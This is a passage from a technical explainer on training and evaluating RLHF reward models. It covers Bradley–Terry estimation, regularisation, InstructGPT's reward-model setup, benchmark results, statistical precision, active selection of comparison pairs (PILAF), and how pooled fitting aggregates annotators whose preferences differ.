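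Statisticians more often use *regularisation*, which changes the objective so that extreme values lower it. Ridge regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared parameters from the log-likelihood. Glickman describes two alternatives that add imaginary results to the data. One gives every pair of competitors a fraction of a win each way. With half a win added to each side, the estimates for two responses become:

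| Record | Maximum likelihood | With half a win added to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wins in 10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 wins in 10 | infinite | 3.04 |
| 1 win in 1 | infinite | 1.10 |

Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate for one win in one comparison as for ten wins in ten, whereas the adjusted estimates differ because ten wins are stronger evidence than one.

Glickman's other alternative gives each competitor a win and a loss against a phantom player whose strength is fixed at zero. This also sets the overall level of the scores, which real comparisons do not determine. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) derives the same two imaginary games from a Bayesian prior on each player's strength. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the most probable parameter values under a prior are a regularised maximum likelihood estimate.

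A developer can't add imaginary comparisons for every text a language model might write, but can soften the existing labels. If the target for a pair is 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at $d=\log 9\approx2.20$. For a pair with one label, this is equivalent to adding an eighth of a win to each side. Zhu and colleagues soften labels gradually, using the model's predictions to update them after each epoch, so that pairs with many comparisons keep their observed rates and rarely compared pairs lose most of their influence. The method improved reward training in their experiments with small choice problems and neural networks.

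### From language model to reward model

Scoring text requires a model that can process language, and preference data are far too few to train one from scratch. Ziegler and colleagues therefore started from GPT-2, whose last layer turns 1,280 features into scores for 50,257 possible tokens. They replaced that layer with a single-output layer, the *scalar head*, which began with random weights, and kept the other layers' weights from training on text prediction. Liu and colleagues describe the common versions of this design, in which the head's input is either the features at the token that marks the end of the response or an average over all tokens. Training on the preference data then adjusts the whole network.

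The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model built on the supervised fine-tuned model, but the appendix says the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. Ouyang and colleagues call this choice mostly historical and report similar results from the other starting points. They used this one reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This was a problem because OpenAI also used the reward model to initialize PPO's value function, a second network that predicts the reward. Running two networks of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

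In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attach two heads to the same features and train one on preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss and the other to predict people's numerical ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. In their experiments, training on the ratings made the reward harder to exploit on prompts unlike those in the training data, even when only the preference head provided the score. However, they used a larger reward model, rather than people, to judge whether responses had really improved.

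### Why pairs from one ranking belong in one batch

An InstructGPT annotator who ranked $K$ responses produced up to $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. With $K=9$, every response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters these pairs across the epoch, so the model can train on the same response in eight separate updates. This is close to training for eight epochs on the responses, and the model can start to memorise which ones annotators preferred.

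The cure was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a *batch*, the set of examples behind one update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

A single update uses the average gradient of all 36 pairs, computed at the same parameter values. Overfitting within the epoch stopped, and validation accuracy and loss both improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because nine responses need only nine scores, whereas 36 separate pairs would need 72. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine responses does not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

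This loss still treats the pairs from one ranking as independent, which they are not. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem because their annotators only picked the best of four responses. Their loss is the negative logarithm of

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

where $y_b$ is the chosen response. This is the first factor of the Plackett–Luce probability, and each judgement enters the likelihood exactly once.

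The two projects' training settings were otherwise similar:

| | Ziegler and colleagues | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 6 billion |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000177 | 0.000009, falling to a tenth of that along a cosine curve |
| Batch | 8 judgements for style, 32 for summaries | 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 pairs |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam |

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and Adam, a standard optimizer, adapts that size for each parameter. With 33,207 training prompts in batches of 64, InstructGPT's reward model received only about 520 updates. Its results depended heavily on the number of epochs but changed little when the learning rate varied by up to 50%.

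### Setting the level and the scale

Preference labels don't determine the overall level of the scores, so Ouyang and colleagues added a constant, or *bias*, to every score before reinforcement learning to make the contractors' demonstrations average zero. A positive score then means that a response scored above the demonstrations' average. But adding the same constant for every prompt cannot make scores comparable between prompts.

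Ziegler and colleagues normalised the scale too, giving the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across responses from the original model. The fixed score of −1 for badly formatted responses therefore placed them one standard deviation below the average. However, the rescaled differences are no longer log odds. If the fitted scores had a standard deviation of 2, normalising would turn a difference of 1, which predicts that the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time, into 0.5. Keeping the same KL coefficient $\beta$ would then make the penalty twice as strong relative to the reward.

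### Accuracy on held-out labels

The usual measure of a reward model is its *accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. To test whether InstructGPT's reward models generalized to people who hadn't labeled the training data, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, holding out each group in turn, with three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data and 69.6 ± 0.9% for those in the held-out group.

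The reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have, since the annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A perfect model would predict an annotator's choice about 84% of the time, because it would not add a second person's mistakes to the first's. Accuracy fell by only 2.8 points on unseen annotators, which is encouraging, but all five groups had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the choices of people whom OpenAI would have turned away.

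Researchers can compare reward models on public benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In all but one category, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The labels come from code checks, majority votes, language-model judges and manual review, so the benchmark mostly tests correctness rather than taste. Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

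*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote a separate prompt for each response to make its style the right one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation suitable for a workshop with teenagers.

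| Reward model | RewardBench 2, % | RMGAP, pairs, % | RMGAP, best of four, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.7 | 42.1 |

The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model scored highest in Malik and colleagues' comparison, ahead of general-purpose models used as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. On RMGAP, it scored lower than the Qwen-based version. These figures can't be compared with InstructGPT's 72.4% to measure progress or decline, because InstructGPT's test used individual people's noisy choices between often similar responses. RMGAP's labels also come from how its prompts were built, but a real user who asked for a plain explanation might still prefer a detailed one.

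Malik and colleagues also trained reward models and found that a second epoch sometimes helped. Eight of their 18 best models were trained for two epochs. Their data, networks and training setups differed from InstructGPT's, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A developer can determine whether a second epoch helps by tracking the loss on validation pairs.

### What accuracy on pairs does not measure

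Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose a reward model ranks 72% of test pairs correctly. If it gives its favoured response a probability of 0.72 every time, its average loss is 0.59. If it gives a probability of 0.99 every time, its accuracy is the same but its loss is 1.30, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 0.5 to every response. The loss on held-out pairs therefore reveals overconfidence, which matters for KL-penalised training.

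Differences in reward can also be too small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the reward varies across the responses a policy produces. Suppose A is truly better than B and B is better than C, and the policy gives A and B about half the time each and almost never C. A reward model that scores A, B and C as 1, 0.98 and −1 ranks every pair correctly but hardly distinguishes A from B, so the policy learns slowly. Scores of 1, −1 and 0 rank B and C in the wrong order, but they move this policy quickly from B to A. For a policy that mostly produced B and C, the same scores would do harm by favoring C over B.

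Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In the example, the variance is 10,000 times smaller under the perfectly accurate scores, which raises this minimum about 22-fold. Multiplying all scores by a constant does not solve the problem, because prompts with closely bunched scores still provide a weak signal compared with the rest. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward with higher variance sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward.

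In some pairs, neither response is better. Asked to name a colour of the rainbow, a model may answer "red" or "green", and if the reward model strongly favours one of them, the policy will learn to repeat it. RewardBench 2 has a category for such questions, which tests whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap in score between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

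Accuracy on pairs also does not determine how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, a common use called *best-of-N sampling*. Choosing correctly among four responses requires three correct comparisons. If errors were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would succeed 34% of the time. The Qwen-based model in the table succeeds 49% of the time because its errors cluster on the same tasks.

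The evidence that benchmark scores predict practical results is mixed. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the quality of the choices and RewardBench 2 scores. The reward models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models' scores on its own benchmark had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two other benchmarks it examined had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14.

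For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided that they shared the policy's base model and had similar training prompts. Reward models built on a different base often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

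## How precise the reward estimate is, and for which responses

A won seven of ten comparisons, which gave a fitted reward difference of 0.85. An estimate from ten new labels by the same annotators might easily be 0.41 (six wins) or 1.39 (eight wins). The spread of such estimates around the true difference is defined only if a true difference exists, so we assume for now that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

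### How much one comparison reveals

The estimate scatters less when the log-likelihood has a sharper peak. For a single label, the second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $d$ is $-p(1-p)$ whichever response the annotator picks, where $p=\sigma(d)$ is the probability that A wins. The quantity $p(1-p)$ is called the *Fisher information* of the comparison, and it adds across independent labels. In large samples, the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is one divided by the square root of the total information.

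At $p=0.7$ each label contributes 0.21 to the Fisher information. Ten labels give a total of 2.1 and a standard error of 0.69, so an approximate 95% interval for the reward difference runs from −0.51 to 2.20. This corresponds to a probability between 38% and 90% that A is preferred. A thousand labels with the same 70% share preferring A reduce the standard error to 0.07 and narrow the probability range to 67–73%.

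Near-certain comparisons carry little information about the reward difference. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.02 at $p=0.98$, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 400 labels at $p=0.5$ and about 5,100 at $p=0.98$. The imprecision hardly affects predicted choices, since A nearly always wins whether the difference is 3.9 or 4.9, but it does affect a KL-penalised policy.

With a linear reward $r_\eta=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, the information from one comparison becomes a matrix,

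$$I_\eta=p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top,$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. A comparison is informative only about the direction in which its responses differ. In the earlier example with correctness and length as features, suppose that a developer has 200 labels and that every choice is close to even. Some pairs set a correct answer against an incorrect one that is 50 words shorter, and the others set it against an incorrect one that is 50 words longer. The standard errors of the fitted reward differences depend on the mix:

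| Pairs in the data | Correct answer is 50 words longer | Correct answer is 50 words shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 199 longer, 1 shorter | 0.14 | 2.00 |
| 100 longer, 100 shorter | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first dataset gives a precise estimate of the combined effect of correctness and extra length, but very imprecise estimates of their separate effects. If a policy later learns to write short correct answers, the dataset provides almost no evidence about how to score them. This is a problem of *coverage*, which is how well the responses in the preference data represent those that a policy of interest would produce.

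### A bound on the error

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this into a guarantee for finite samples. They take the features as fixed, with length at most $L$, and the true weights $\eta^*$ as having length at most $B$ and summing to zero. For $n$ comparisons, $m$ features and any $\lambda>0$, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

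$$\|\hat\eta-\eta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma=1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take when reward differences are at most $2LB$. (The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof derives $2LB$.)

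The norm on the left is $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. With $\lambda=0$, it equals the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences over the pairs that annotators compared, so the bound applies to that average. The error for a single pair with feature difference $v$ can be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}v}$. In the dataset with 199 pairs of one kind and one of the other, this factor is 1.0 for the common kind and 14.1 for the rare one.

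The bound gives the rate at which errors shrink, but it is too loose to use as an error bar. If rewards can differ by up to 6, $1/\gamma$ is about 405. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the right-hand side is at least $82\,C$. Unless $C$ is much smaller than 1, this is larger than the maximum possible difference between rewards, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the error.

### When the highest fitted reward is a mistake

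A reward estimate with a small error on the compared pairs can still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four responses and two features that matter, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Annotators never see response 4, which is the best.

Response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.27. If it does, that single label pushes the first weight to the upper limit set by the constraints on $\eta$. The table shows this outcome for $n=1{,}001$, assuming the other thousand labels give the correct second weight. Rewards and standard errors are relative to response 3, and the standard errors are calculated as if every choice were 50–50.

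| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Standard error | Fitted reward minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.90 | 1.46 | 2.00 | −0.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.00 | 1.36 | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A policy that maximises the fitted reward picks response 1, one of the two bad responses. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not help, because they give no information about the first weight. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

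The last column shows the remedy, *pessimism*, which subtracts a measure of uncertainty from each fitted reward and maximises the result. Response 4 now scores highest, although nobody judged it. It differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, so a thousand labels help estimate its reward. Coverage here depends on a response's features, not on whether that particular text appeared in the data. With a penalty of two standard errors, response 3 would have scored highest instead, and the loss in reward would have been only 0.1. With more data, response 4 would score highest under that penalty too.

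Zhu and colleagues define the penalty through a confidence set, which contains every $\eta$ within the error bound of the estimate. Their policy maximises the expected reward under the least favourable $\eta$ in the set. Since labels depend only on differences in reward, they subtract a reference vector from the features, as the table does with response 3. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. The policy's loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses, but not on how well they cover bad ones. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

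The method requires optimising over a confidence set, which is not practical for a large network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The resemblance is loose, because the KL penalty depends on the reference policy's probabilities and doesn't account for how many similar responses were labelled.

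### Full rankings and split pairs

Zhu and colleagues compare splitting each ranking into pairs, as was done for InstructGPT, with maximising the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. If the Plackett–Luce model is true, both estimates converge to the true weights, but the whole-ranking estimate has the smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three random features and up to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking estimate had a smaller error with four responses per ranking and with nine, and the gap was wider with nine.

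The information lost by splitting is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. For each judgement, the table gives the number of independent pair comparisons that would carry the same information.

| Judgement | Pairs after splitting | Worth when split | Worth as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of four | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Ranking of nine | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Choosing only the best of four responses, as Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to do, gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons. Splitting a ranking of nine responses into pairs loses about an eighth of the information, a modest loss in exchange for simpler code. The greater problem is that software that treats the 36 pairs as independent will report a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.8.

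### Why textbook intervals do not carry over

Dependence within rankings is the easiest problem to fix. Zhu and colleagues give the correct large-sample covariance for rankings split into pairs, which replaces the assumed variance of each ranking's gradient with its actual variance. If a developer freezes the network's features and fits only the last layer to a fixed set of comparisons, they can use this covariance to compute confidence intervals for reward differences with standard statistical methods.

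Adaptive collection, in which early labels influence what annotators see later, is harder to handle. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and the policy stops producing A if A wins three or fewer of the first ten comparisons. Otherwise, annotators compare the pair 90 more times. A's recorded win rate then averages 46% rather than 50%, because a lucky start is diluted by later labels but an unlucky one may end collection before that can happen. The likelihood is still correct, as it was for repeated rounds of collection, but textbook intervals rely on estimates being scattered symmetrically around the true value, which is no longer the case.

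When training changes all of the reward network's parameters, many settings fit the labels equally well, so the information matrix has no inverse. Early stopping also ends training before the likelihood reaches its maximum. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the curvature of the reward in its parameters adds a term that does not shrink as the data grow. They leave open how to remove it. Liu and colleagues add that classical intervals are designed for a fixed list of items, which RLHF does not have.

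### Guarantees for the policy instead

Much of the recent theory bounds the loss of the resulting policy instead of computing intervals for the reward. Chen and colleagues criticise standard RLHF for ignoring reward uncertainty, and present value-incentivised preference optimisation, which accounts for it without computing an interval. For a fixed dataset, the method adds a penalty to the reward model's training loss that grows with the value the best policy could achieve under that reward. If two reward functions fit the labels equally well, training therefore favours the one under which the best policy would achieve a lower value.

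When annotators can judge new responses, the method flips the sign of the penalty, an approach called *optimism*. Training then favours more promising reward estimates, the policy tries responses that those estimates score highly, and new labels can correct the mistakes. With either sign, the method measures value relative to a fixed policy, so shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged. With linear rewards and online collection, the total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$.

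Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that neither optimism nor pessimism is necessary when the objective includes a KL penalty. Their "greedy" policy maximises the penalised objective as if the fitted reward were correct, which differs from always picking the highest-scoring response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any such reward gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy, which limits how much probability an overrated response can gain.

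The penalty also limits the loss from small errors in the reward estimate. In the earlier example with two responses and $\beta=0.5$, the true reward difference of 0.69 leads to a policy that answers A 80% of the time. Overestimating the difference by 0.1 lowers the penalised objective by 0.0015, and overestimating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.0054, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, and so does the loss. For a policy that simply maximises reward, the loss cannot in general fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$. For online collection, where one response of each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, Wu and colleagues prove that the total loss grows only as $\log T$.

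The four-response counterexample still holds. For a fixed dataset, the guarantee requires the data to cover every pair of responses that the reference policy can produce. If the reference policy sometimes gives response 4, the data do not meet this requirement, because no comparison includes that response.

The constants are a further difficulty. For a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons that suffices is

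$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\cdot\frac{c\,\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $c$ measures coverage and $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The first factor is about 120 at $\beta=1$ and about 80 billion at $\beta=0.1$. Wu and colleagues' simulations, with linear models, six possible responses and $\beta=1$, found that greedy and optimistic methods improved at similar rates, with greedy slightly behind. That supports the theory where the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty the policy comes close to pure maximisation, and the case for allowing for uncertainty returns.

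### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer who can choose the comparisons can use Fisher information to plan them. A *D-optimal* design is the set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of their summed information matrices, which makes the confidence region for $\eta$ as small as possible. In the example with correctness and length, the determinant is 625 for the balanced dataset and 12.4 for the lopsided one, so the lopsided dataset's confidence region has about seven times the area. Adding one more pair of the rare kind to the lopsided dataset would double the determinant, while adding one of the common kind would raise it by half a per cent.

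The calculation requires $p$, which depends on the reward that the developer is trying to estimate. In practice, the developer uses a preliminary estimate of that reward. Liu and colleagues caution that these designs often use a local approximation to the reward model, and that few studies have examined how good this approximation is for deep networks.

Other methods choose one comparison at a time, usually the one the current model is most uncertain about. If uncertainty means the unpredictability of the label, these methods would select two near-copies of the same answer, because the predicted probability that either is preferred is close to 0.5. Labeling that pair would add almost no information, since the answers' features barely differ. Selecting by the variance of the estimated reward *difference* avoids such pairs. Asghari and colleagues selected pairs by reward uncertainty in their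 most label-efficient version of online training.

The developer may also choose which annotator labels a comparison. In a simple model, annotator $j$ has a reliability $\kappa_j$ that multiplies reward differences, so the choice probability is $p_j=\sigma(\kappa_j\,\Delta r)$ and the information from one label is $\kappa_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. A label from an annotator with $\kappa=2$ carries 3.3 times as much information as one from an annotator with $\kappa=1$ when the two responses differ by 0.5 in reward, but only one-thirteenth as much when they differ by 4. At the larger difference, the more reliable annotator almost never picks the worse response, so their labels provide little information about the size of the gap, while the other annotator's occasional mistakes help to measure it. This comparison assumes that the developer already knows both values of $\kappa$.

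Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together, including one based on a D-optimal design. Many such methods treat an annotator as equally reliable on every topic, although someone who judges poems well may judge code poorly.

### PILAF

A design that estimates every reward weight well may use many labels on distinctions that hardly affect the policy. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, instead ask which pairs would most improve the policy's true objective, expected latent reward minus the KL penalty. In their general result, as with Fisher information, a pair is most useful when its two responses have nearly equal rewards, which makes the choice hard to predict, but those rewards respond very differently to changes in the parameters.

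They work with DPO, in which the policy $\pi$ itself supplies the reward, as $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. PILAF draws both responses from the current policy half the time. In the other half, one response comes from a policy $\pi^+$ proportional to $\pi e^{r}$, which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other comes from $\pi^-$, proportional to $\pi e^{-r}$, which partly undoes it. Sampling exactly from these distributions over whole responses is impractical, so PILAF adjusts the logits at each token:

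$$h^{+}=(1+\beta)\,h-\beta\,h_{\text{ref}},\qquad h^{-}=(1-\beta)\,h+\beta\,h_{\text{ref}}.$$

If $\beta=0.1$ and training has raised the probability of one of two possible tokens from 50% to 80%, then $\pi^+$ gives that token 82% and $\pi^-$ gives it 78%. The change at each token is small but can add up over a long response.

Feng and colleagues prove that, in an exact version of the scheme, a step that reduces the loss on the labels also moves the policy in the direction that most increases the true objective, up to a second-order error. They also show that the estimate is most precise in the directions where errors would most reduce the policy's performance. The exact version weights prompts and varies the half-and-half split using normalising constants that take too much computation to calculate. The practical version sets these constants to 1, so the proofs apply to it only approximately.

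The experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data with $\beta=0.1$. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, supplied the labels in place of annotators. In the iterative setting, it labelled a large batch of responses before the policy was trained on them, and in the online setting, it supplied new labels at every step. The experiments compared PILAF with three other methods: ordinary sampling, taking the best and worst of eight samples according to DPO's own reward, and a hybrid that draws one response from the policy and one from the reference policy and uses a modified loss. The objective was the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

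| Sampling | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The hybrid's online objective here is calculated from its reward and KL divergence; the paper prints −8.96. PILAF has the best objective with either value. Staying closer to the reference policy accounts for about three quarters of PILAF's advantage over ordinary sampling in the iterative setting and nearly 90% online. The hybrid draws its pairs much as Wu and colleagues' online method does, yet it did worst online. Its modified loss may be the reason, but a good theoretical growth rate does not ensure the best use of a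 limited number of labels.

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the same final reward as competing methods with about 40% less training. Feng and colleagues count this as a saving in both labels and computation, but the saving in labels is more convincing. A PILAF pair takes three forward passes on average, compared with two for an ordinary pair, so sampling 60% as many pairs still takes 90% as much computation. Using more computation per pair to reduce the number of labels is worthwhile when human labels cost over a dollar each.

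The labels followed the Bradley–Terry model by construction, and the model that supplied them also scored the results. The experiments therefore test PILAF under the conditions its theory assumes. Human annotators might find pairs of nearly equal reward harder to judge than the logistic function predicts. If so, the comparisons that are most informative in theory would have the least reliable labels.

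## What is estimated when annotators differ or the model is wrong

The standard errors so far were derived assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If no reward function reproduces the true label probabilities, the model is *misspecified*. The estimate usually still converges to some value as labels accumulate, but that value is a compromise between labels that no single reward function can explain.

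### The closest Bradley–Terry reward

Let $p$ be the true probability that a label favours $y$ over $y'$, across the whole pool of annotators, and let $q=\sigma(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y'))$ be the model's prediction. The expected loss for one label on this pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on $\theta$. As labels accumulate, maximum likelihood therefore approaches the parameters that minimise

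$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;(y,y')\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the reward whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true label probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. If the model is correct, a single reward can match the true probabilities for every pair, so the weights don't matter. If the model is wrong, the estimated reward depends partly on the weights.

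The cycle from Dong and colleagues is an extreme case. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The fitted rewards, with the lowest set to zero, depend entirely on which pairs the developer collects:

| Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B–C and C–A | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| C–A and A–B | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
| All three equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

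Any of the three responses can come first, although the annotators are the same throughout.

Preferences with a consistent order can also violate the Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the violation with a quantity computed from the log odds around triangles of responses, which is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry reward exists. In the earlier pool where half the annotators chose at random, the log odds are 0.80 for A over B and for B over C, so the model requires 1.60 for A over C. The actual value is 1.05, which is 0.55 too low. If annotators never compare A with C, the fitted rewards predict that A would be preferred to C 83% of the time, when the true share is 74%. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the prediction falls to 78%.

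Each round of collecting new pairs from an improved policy makes the estimate more precise where it matters. If the model is wrong, each round also changes the value the estimate converges to.

### A strong minority and a mild majority

Suppose 30% of annotators value response A above B by 4, and the other 70% value B above A by 1. The mean difference is $0.3\times4-0.7\times1=0.5$ in A's favour. If each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, A wins

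$$0.3\,\sigma(4)+0.7\,\sigma(-1)\approx0.48$$

of the labels, and the fitted difference is −0.07. With a 50:50 reference policy and $\beta=0.5$, the best policy for the fitted reward answers A 47% of the time. For the mean utility, it would be 73%.

The logistic function causes the discrepancy. Someone with a preference of strength 1 picks their favourite 73% of the time, and someone with a preference of strength 4 picks it 98% of the time. These rates are 23 and 48 percentage points above chance, so four times the strength has only about twice the influence. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same general tendency for pooled fitting to give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different estimator.

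The fitted reward predicts labels correctly, since B does win 52% of them, but it can be badly wrong as a guide to what serves people best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant for college applicants whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it means some students never learn how they could pay for college.

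The mean looks like the better rule here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Another problem is that labels do not fix the unit of reward, so an annotator with a preference of strength 1 who answers four times as consistently looks the same as one with a preference of strength 4. Calling the minority's preference stronger therefore assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

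The result matches majority rule only by luck. If the 70% preferred B by 0.5 instead of 1, A would win 56% of the labels and the fitted reward would favour A, even though most annotators prefer B. Pooled fitting mixes the number of annotators on each side with the strength of their preferences, and I can see no independent argument for the particular mixture that the logistic function produces. Liu and colleagues see the central statistical problem as deciding whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust aggregate.

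More labels of the same kind cannot reveal the mean reward difference. A population in which everyone prefers B by 0.07 gives the same 48%, but its mean difference is −0.07 instead of 0.5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that such pairs of populations exist for any nonlinear link between rewards and choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise finds that expected reward cannot be learned from anonymous preferences.

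Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by mean utility if people's deviations from that mean are independent and identically distributed across responses, and the distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. These conditions may roughly hold for two summaries of a news article, but not for a paragraph about grants that a few readers need and the rest skip.

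### Pooled fitting as a Borda count

Recall that, with unlimited labels and a separate reward for each response, the fitted reward ranks responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. This is the *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, and the result holds even if annotators share no true reward. To see why, set the derivative of the expected loss to zero, which gives, for every response $y$ to a prompt,

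$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[p(y\succ y')\big].$$

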